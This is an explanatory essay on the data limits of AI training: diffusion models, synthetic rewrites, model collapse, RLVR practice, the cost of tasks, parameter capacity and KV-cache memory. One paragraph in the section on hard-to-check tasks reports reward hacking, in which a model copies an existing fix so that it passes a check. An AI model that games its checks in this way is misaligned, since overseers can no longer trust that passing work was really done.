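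Much of this advantage seems to come from comparing diffusion models with autoregressive models that were too weakly regularised. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60, and its autoregressive counterpart reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small autoregressive lead may not be real. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also traces the benefit mainly to the random removal of tokens, and finds that autoregressive models can match it with suitable regularisation.

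Hiding tokens still seems to help a little. When Xu and colleagues trained well-regularised autoregressive models on partly hidden text as well as the original, the gain was equivalent to about 1.3 times as much distinct text. That is useful, but far short of the most dramatic claim for diffusion, Ni and colleagues' forecast that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before getting worse. Such a run would take $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations by the six-operations rule, and nobody has reported trying it.

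### Rewriting documents

Instead of showing a model the same page ten times, a developer can have another model turn it into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. These rewrites are a form of synthetic data, and many pretraining datasets now include them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out what share of the training text should consist of rewrites once the developer has to pay for producing them. They fitted the law

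$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(s) + F(s,D,T)$$

where $s$ is the share of training tokens that are rewrites and $T$ the amount of original text available. The first two terms are the familiar penalties for a small model and little training. $E(s)$ takes the place of the fixed floor in the older law:

$$E(s) = E_0 - \lambda_n \ln\big[(1-s) + \rho_n s\big] - \lambda_s \ln\big[s + \rho_s(1-s)\big]$$

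The first logarithm penalizes too little original text, and the second penalizes too few rewrites. The constants $\rho_n$ and $\rho_s$ express how well each kind of text can substitute for the other. If rewrites were perfect substitutes for originals, $\rho_n$ would be 1 and the first penalty would vanish. Otherwise, a larger share of rewrites raises the first penalty and lowers the second, so a mixture can give the lowest floor.

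The last term, $F$, is a penalty for repetition:

$$F = P(1-s)^{q}\max\left(0,\ \frac{(1-s)D}{T} - 1\right)$$

It is zero until the training run needs more original tokens than exist and has to repeat some. $P$ and $q$ are fitted constants.

The rewriter has to read each original token and write a new one, at two operations per parameter each time. With $N_r$ for the rewriter's parameters, the total cost is

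$$C = 6ND + 4N_r sD.$$

If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, each rewritten token takes two-thirds more computation than an original one. A much smaller rewriter adds almost no computation. In the paper's largest run, a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters produced 32 per cent of the text for a model with 22 billion, which added less than 2 per cent to the computation. This helps explain why the best share of rewritten text rises with the computing budget. In tests with plentiful original text, that share rose from under 10 per cent at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to 32 per cent at $10^{22}$.

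Roberts and colleagues predicted the 32 per cent from runs that used at most a thirty-third of that computation. They then trained four models at the full budget, with shares of 0, 32, 50 and 100 per cent. The model with 32 per cent did best on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from 16 sources, and its loss was within 1.1 per cent of the forecast.

This model also predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than its own rewriter did, although the rewriter had taken about ten times as much computation to train. The rewrites explain only part of this, because a model trained on original text alone already beat the rewriter on six of those ten, and the margins on the other four were under 1 per cent. The rewriter stayed slightly ahead on average, mainly because it was much better at code. So a model can surpass the rewriter it learns from, but this one didn't do so by much.

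A second set of tests, by Roberts and colleagues, comes closer to a real shortage because it used only 5 billion tokens of original text. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter for each was a model of the same size that had been trained on the same text once. To teach it to follow instructions, they added 1,000 rewrites by a stronger model, 7 million tokens in all. With original text alone, loss began to rise once the training budget exceeded three passes over the text. With rewrites mixed in, models of every size reached a lower loss than they could through repetition alone. For the largest model, the best of the tested shares of rewrites rose from 13 per cent at a budget of three passes to 71 per cent at 24. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but for general questions and answers the original text was better at budgets of up to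 six passes.

These results all come from small training runs. By the six-operations rule, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. That is about 3,600 times the largest run in the rewriting study and about 17,000 times the largest run in its test of scarce text. The leading models of 2026 probably took even more. A law that predicted correctly over a factor of 33 may not hold when extended by a factor of several thousand.

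### Model collapse

Training models on text that other models wrote carries its own risk. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues argued that when each generation of models learns from the output of the last, quality and variety disappear. They called this model collapse.

It begins with rare material. Suppose one page in a million describes a particular dialect, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million pages. The chance that none of them mentions the dialect is

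$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

If none of the pages used to train a model contains a particular dialect, the model can't learn that the dialect exists, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Over many generations, rare cases drop out and the output narrows towards the most typical text. Models also make errors because of their limited size and imperfect training, and later generations inherit these too.

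In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation of each short block of text, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each generation's training data.

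Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, built their reply on that difference. Developers don't normally throw away their human text when they get synthetic text, so they compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new data to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could work out the result exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total by generation $i$ and contributes only $1/i^2$ as much error, so the total never exceeds

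$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first generation. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their loss rose when new stories replaced the old ones and stayed roughly level when the stories accumulated.

A weakness of this reply is that its comparison holds neither computation nor data equal, as Kim and colleagues note. A dataset that accumulates gets larger every generation and takes more computation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) let the pool grow but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size, and performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. More pessimistically, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in theory, in *Strong Model Collapse*, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. By "collapse"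 they mean that the loss stops falling, whereas in the *Nature* paper the model gets steadily worse.

The rewriting experiments suggest that a careful developer can avoid the *Nature* scenario. The rewriter starts from a human document each time, and the original text stays in the mixture. Roberts and colleagues also used only web pages collected before 2023, to reduce machine-written text among their originals. Developers who want recent writing can't take that precaution, so their risk grows gradually with the share of machine-written pages. The experiments also cover only one generation, so they provide little evidence about models trained on the output of models that were trained on rewrites.

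### What information a rewrite can add

It may seem odd that a rewrite can help at all. A theorem called the data processing inequality sets a limit. Let $W$ stand for the facts of the world, $S$ for everything the rewriter has learned from or read, and $Y$ for what it writes. The rewriter has no access to the world except through $S$, and therefore

$$I(W;Y) \leq I(W;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However many documents the rewriter produces, together they can't reveal more about the world than its sources did.

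A model that rewrites training text may draw on much more than the document in front of it. In the tests with plentiful text, the rewriter had trained on large collections of good mathematics and code that the original web pages lacked. Training a new model on the rewrites alone cut its error on code by almost half compared with training on the original pages alone. The new model presumably learned some of what the rewriter had learned, which is useful but adds no information that some developer hadn't already collected. It can't help a developer whose rewriter has already trained on everything available.

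The tests with scarce text are more informative here, because the rewriter had read almost nothing that the new model lacked, yet its rewrites still helped. The theorem limits how much information a text contains, but it doesn't limit how easily a model can learn that information from limited text and training. If one article says a bridge opened in 1932 and another says a different bridge opened in 1936, a rewrite can ask which opened first and give the answer. A model might not have made that connection from the original sentences. Research that Roberts and colleagues review supports this explanation. In one study, a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion, and in another, the advantage of larger rewriters levelled off at about 3 billion. If rewrites helped mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, larger rewriters should help more.

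Some of the benefit may not depend on new wording. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on both that text and the original text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. They suggest that training on such a mixture works like a hidden ensemble of the old and new models. Roberts and colleagues compared rewriting with plain repetition but not with ensembles, so it is unclear whether rewriting or ensembling gets more out of the same text.

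Rewriting also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a better collection of web pages. The best human text may therefore benefit least, which is a problem if that is the text developers hope to stretch. A rewriter cannot supply the length of the bridge if none of its sources gives it, and if it guesses, it adds an error. For facts that nobody has written down, a developer needs people, measurements, or tasks whose results a program can check.

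## The case that AI systems can produce their own training data by practice

A system that tries something and sees what happens gets a result that nobody had to write down first, unlike a system that rewrites existing text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) bases its answer to the data shortage on this difference. Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

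Silver and Sutton think that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They argue that any fixed method of producing synthetic data also stops helping once the model outgrows it, while experience can get more instructive as the learner improves. Their precedent is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and Go and learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. It found strategies that changed how people play both games. A later program, AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

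They also argue that imitation limits what a system can learn. A system trained only on expert answers from 300 years ago would explain the physical world in Newton's terms, and more text from the same period wouldn't correct it. Human graders limit a system in a similar way, because it can't learn a better method if they mark that method down.

These precedents come from subjects where success is unusually easy to check. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, so a computer can produce this kind of experience as fast as it can calculate. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this kind never moved beyond simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect real-world signals, such as a student's exam results or a patient's resting heart rate, to close that gap.

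### One round of practice

For language models, the main form of practice so far is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes eight attempts, each a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. A program compares each answer with the correct one and gives a reward $r$ of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If two attempts succeed, the average reward $\bar{r}$ is 0.25. The program then scores each attempt against that average:

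$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The two successful attempts score +0.75 and the six failures score −0.25. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides the scores by the spread of the rewards.) The next attempts come from a slightly better model. For programming, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

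People only need to supply the problem and a way to check the answer, and the model writes the reasoning and the answer.

### How little a pass or a fail conveys

If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the result of one attempt conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when passing and failing are equally likely. When the model almost always fails or almost always passes, the result is nearly certain in advance and conveys almost nothing. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the scores $A_i$ are zero and the parameters don't change.

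| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 8 attempts all get the same result | Chance that 64 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% | 94% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 85% | 27% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 10% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 98% | 0.14 | 85% | 27% |

Ordinary text conveys far more information per token than a pass-or-fail check. At a loss of 2, each token of text carries about 2.9 bits that the model failed to predict. According to *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an attempt at a difficult task already averaged around 100,000 tokens in 2025, and a pass-or-fail check returns at most one bit for the whole attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because much of what is unpredictable in text is an author's arbitrary choice of words, whereas the single bit bears directly on whether the method worked. But the difference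 helps explain why practice takes so much computation, and why developers start from a pretrained model, since a model that produced random tokens would almost never pass.

Developers therefore choose tasks by how often a model succeeds at them. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. They found that buyers want tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70 per cent, a developer might drop the task for harder ones. So although a model can make unlimited attempts, it learns from each task only for a while, and developers need a steady supply of harder tasks.

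### Tasks that are hard to check

Developers first used practice in mathematics and programming because answers there are easy to check, but even in programming, tests can miss much of what matters, such as how well a program is designed. In medicine or law, developers often pay experts to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a person or another model grades each attempt against it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency doctor who does this work with cases from her own career. Rubrics extend practice to many more subjects, but they also bring back the human judgement that Silver and Sutton see as a limit.

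Models also learn to exploit weak checks, which researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to fix an old version of a program may find the corrected version in the project's records and copy it. The copy passes the check, so training makes copying more likely. The problem is worst on hard tasks. If a model solves a task honestly in 2 per cent of attempts and cheats successfully in another 10 per cent, five-sixths of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it solved the task honestly in half of its attempts and cheated at the same rate, one-sixth would be cheats. The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

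Feedback from the physical world is slow as well. If each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a laboratory running 1,000 at once would have needed about 270 years. A simulation is faster, but the model learns the simulation's errors. Practice therefore leaves the limit on data supply largely in place for questions that only measurement can answer.

### Whether practice creates new abilities

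If practice only brings out what a model had already learned from text, the supply of text still limits what the model can do. To test whether practice does more than that, researchers compare the model before and after training, giving each version many attempts at every problem. They count a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@k. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$.

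Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises one rate to 90 per cent but lowers the other to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

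Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model could solve about 9 per cent more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

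A model given hundreds of tries can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. In one set of school mathematics questions, the original model had reached the right answer to 25 such problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. They also tried distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model beat its original at every number of attempts. On this evidence, models gained new abilities from a stronger model's solutions, while practice mostly made their existing abilities more reliable.

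*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes that conclusion by tracking individual problems instead of totals. ("Overtraining" here means too much reinforcement learning, not extra pretraining.) In both a mathematics validation set and a separate test, some problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. More problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the total. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had initially failed in all eight attempts, it beat the original on difficult tests even with 256 attempts. The reply is strong because it explains the decline that Yue and colleagues measured and shows a way to avoid it.

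*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on parts a model can already solve lets it build solutions it did not have before. As a simplified example, suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem within 256 attempts is about 1 in 4,000. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, its chance of solving the whole problem in a single attempt is 36 per cent. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because the model could already do every step but would hardly ever have produced the complete solution.

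Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. This suggests the features were new, though they may have been present earlier but too weak to measure. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the models' final outputs but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. Both findings could be right, since they concern different parts of what a model does.

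*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of practice depends on the task. Practice makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. This seems the most plausible reading, and it fits how rewards work, since a model that never passes a task gets no signal from it. Theoretical work reviewed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also supports it, finding that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already produces good answers often enough. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the original ones.

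Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now attempting a more radical version. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains systems by reinforcement learning, with no pretraining and no human data. If this works outside games and formal proofs, the argument that human text limits AI progress will be much weaker.

### What developers pay for tasks and experts

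Developers now buy tasks much as they once bought text. Barber and Denain found that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and that a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. Many tasks also need an environment, the simulated setting in which the model acts. An environment that copies an ordinary website costs around $20,000, and one estimate for a good copy of Slack, an office messaging service, was about $300,000. Developers can combine such copies to simulate a realistic job. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes one in which the model receives a Slack message halfway through its work asking it to change a feature.

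Real websites would be cheaper to use, but their owners can refuse. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool. Some websites are therefore closed to developers, as some web text is.

Erdil and colleagues argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task makes little sense, because the computation used to train on it costs more. They assume 64 attempts at the task in each training run, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. They also value computation at the price customers pay, and a developer's own cost may be much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic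 kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026.

The market is growing quickly. Scale AI, a large data supplier, said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier, as Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent of this came from developers of foundation models, and about two-thirds went to the experts, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese article relaying a report by The Information. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In July Mercor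 bought a company that builds training environments, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

Figures for the whole industry are less certain. Gold cites an analyst's estimate that it is worth at least $17 billion, but that could mean yearly sales or the value of the companies. Mercor alone reached a valuation of $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, but that spending covers more than environments. None of these figures includes the tasks that companies build from their own users' work, as makers of coding assistants can.

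Money doesn't yet seem to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computation for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The people who build tasks complain more about quality than about money. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. More environments also don't automatically make a model more general. Scale AI's head of product for reinforcement learning environments told Kantrowitz that skills carry over to unfamiliar situations to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations".

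A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. If a model made 64 attempts at each task, with 100,000 tokens per attempt, and repeated this in five training runs, it would write 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3. If every check returned only a pass or a fail, the results would contain at most 20 megabytes of information. In mathematics and programming, then, developers now lack hard tasks with sound checks more than they lack text. The same change is under way in office work, at a price that large developers can pay. It has progressed least in subjects where only people or slow experiments can judge an answer. In every subject, developers still need enough human text to give a model its first successes.

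## How much a model can hold in its parameters and its context

Practice can supply new training data, but whatever a model learns from it has to fit in the model's parameters, and whatever the model reads during a task has to fit in its context window. Some engineers expect parameters and context to limit AI systems before a shortage of data does. Both take up physical memory in proportion to what they hold, and chips have to read much of that memory again for every token the model writes. Sha Rabii, whose company Majestic Labs designs computers with unusually large memories, told CNBC that performance now depends on the size and speed of a system's memory (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*).

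### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models can store in their parameters, using biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote a short biography. No model could guess these details from general knowledge, so the amount of information was known exactly. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and the name and other details brought the total to about 50 bits per person.

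Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate how much information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can learn the biographies of about 4 million people.

Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much like naming the website it came from, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The amount of factual knowledge a model can store therefore depends on the quality of its training data as well as the model's size.

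In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings of tokens instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held exactly 704 bits of information and had no pattern to learn. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more strings until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

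The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted any information that helped a model predict a string it had seen, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, which their earlier work had shown a model could also use to answer questions. Their lower figure is probably the better guide to usable knowledge.

### A trillion parameters beside the training text

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 250 to 450 gigabytes. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 take up about 60 terabytes as plain text, or 130 to 240 times the model's capacity. Much of that text is predictable, so a fairer comparison counts only the information a good model fails to predict. At a loss of 2 nats per token, this is about 2.9 bits per token. The total is still 5.4 terabytes, or 12 to 22 times the model's capacity.

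The ratio is similar for V4-Pro, a real model of about this size from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the same calculation, the text contained 17 to 30 times as much information as the model could hold. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from a measurement on models with at most 20 million parameters, which are tens of thousands of times smaller.

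A model this size can't keep a copy of its training text, but that may not hurt it much. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full. They started to get better at predicting new passages only when the training text exceeded their capacity, presumably because they then had to store patterns that many passages shared. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of factual knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters.

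Capacity matters more for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of correct answers. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models have been getting better at reasoning for their size. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed, which somewhat exaggerates the link between size and accuracy but does not obviously explain the lack of improvement over time.

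DeepSeek's results show the same split. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares that model with V4-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice examination, against V4-Pro's 73.5. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored 42.3 per cent against 55.2. Better training made up for the smaller size on the examination but not on factual recall.

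Developers can add parameters without adding much computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored nearly as much per parameter as an ordinary one, although it used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time. All the parameters still need memory, however. Storing each one in fewer bits reduces the memory needed, but it can also reduce capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded parameters after training, 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in 4 bits but trained the model with that rounding in place, which may avoid much of the loss.

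V4.1-Flash also stores 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, separate from its main 552 billion. The last two to four tokens determine which entries the model uses, so the system can fetch them in advance from the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper than the memory beside the processor. A developer can therefore pay for more parameters so that a model stores more facts, and can keep some of those parameters in the cheaper memory. Developers can also leave the facts in documents that the model searches, which the next section covers.

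### Attention and the key-value cache

Language models use a step called attention to bring in information from earlier in the text. For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, then takes a weighted average of their values $v_i$:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

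Here $d$ is the length of each list, and the weights $a_i$ add up to one. The better a key matches the query, the more its token contributes. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, so that different heads can detect different relationships.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is

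$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \times n$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ the length of each key or value, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $n$ the number of tokens. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies the formula to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each. That gives 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's parameters take up. The text itself would take up only about 4 megabytes.

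### Ways to shrink the cache

Reducing any factor in the formula saves memory, and developers have worked on nearly all of them. The table's figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The last column shows how much memory a million tokens would need, even for models that don't accept that many.

| Model | How it stores keys and values | Bytes per token | One million tokens |
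|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Separately for every head | 819,200 | 819 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | Eight query heads share each pair | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Sixteen query heads share each pair | 516,000 | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One compressed list per layer for all heads | 70,000 | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed, shared between layers, 4-bit | 890 | 0.9 GB |

V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes of long-range cache per token because it stores few entries and keeps each one small. Only 4 of its 40 layers create entries, and the others reuse them. Three of those four layers merge every two tokens into one entry, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token, while an ordinary 40-layer model would store 40. Each entry takes 356 bytes because most of its numbers use only 4 bits. Every layer also keeps a separate cache of the last 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.

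Compression of this kind loses detail. Singh's review of published results finds that simple rounding starts to do serious damage below 4 bits, while more careful methods reach 3 bits with little loss. DeepSeek reports only marginal harm from its 4-bit cache, but it kept 8 bits for the most recent tokens because they were more sensitive to rounding. Outsiders can't easily tell how much all the compression together reduces performance. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 per cent on LongBench-V2, a test with long documents. The earlier V4-Flash, with about half as many parameters and four times the long-range cache per token, scored 44.7, and V4-Pro scored 51.5. Compression may explain why V4.1-Flash scored lower than V4-Pro, but so may its smaller size.

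Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads. A small indexing step scores the stored entries, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones (512 in V4.1-Flash). Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. But if the indexing step misses a relevant entry, the model answers without it. Sparse attention alone doesn't save storage, because any entry might be needed later.

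Some systems delete cache entries instead. StreamingLLM, one of the methods Singh reviews, keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. This lets it process millions of tokens in a fixed amount of memory, but it can't retrieve anything from the deleted middle. More selective methods keep about a quarter of the cache with little loss on average, but they can fail suddenly on tasks where any earlier detail might matter later.

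Recurrent models replace the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, which they update after every token. In a common version called linear attention, each head keeps a square grid of numbers $S$ and adds the product of each new value and key to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

When each list has 128 numbers, the grid holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary cache uses for 64 tokens, and it stays that size however long the text gets. But it can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. After that, new additions blur old ones, and the model has to learn what to discard before it sees later questions. Developers therefore often combine linear attention with full attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has three layers of a refined version of linear attention for every layer of full attention, so only a quarter of its layers have a growing cache.

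### Advertised and usable context

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 11 models answering questions about documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points as the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and it fell most on questions that required combining information from several documents. On those questions, Qwen3 Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, fell from 93 to 61 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58 per cent at 128,000 tokens, while a model a hundredth of its size scored 79 per cent at 32,000.

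Longer contexts also hurt systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70 per cent of tasks when the material was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96 per cent. Accuracy fell quickly as the material grew, although GPT-5.2's accuracy was more consistent. At the longer lengths, the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight ones. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their context, found that every model did worse with longer contexts. GPT-5.1 held up best, solving 16.2 per cent of tasks above 32,000 tokens.

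More recent models still have this problem. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on up to 512,000 tokens. Models that performed similarly on simple recall differed in how well they tracked changing information and inferred patterns from examples, and performance on both fell as the context grew. Post-training often made these abilities worse, so developers may be able to recover some of the loss by training differently.

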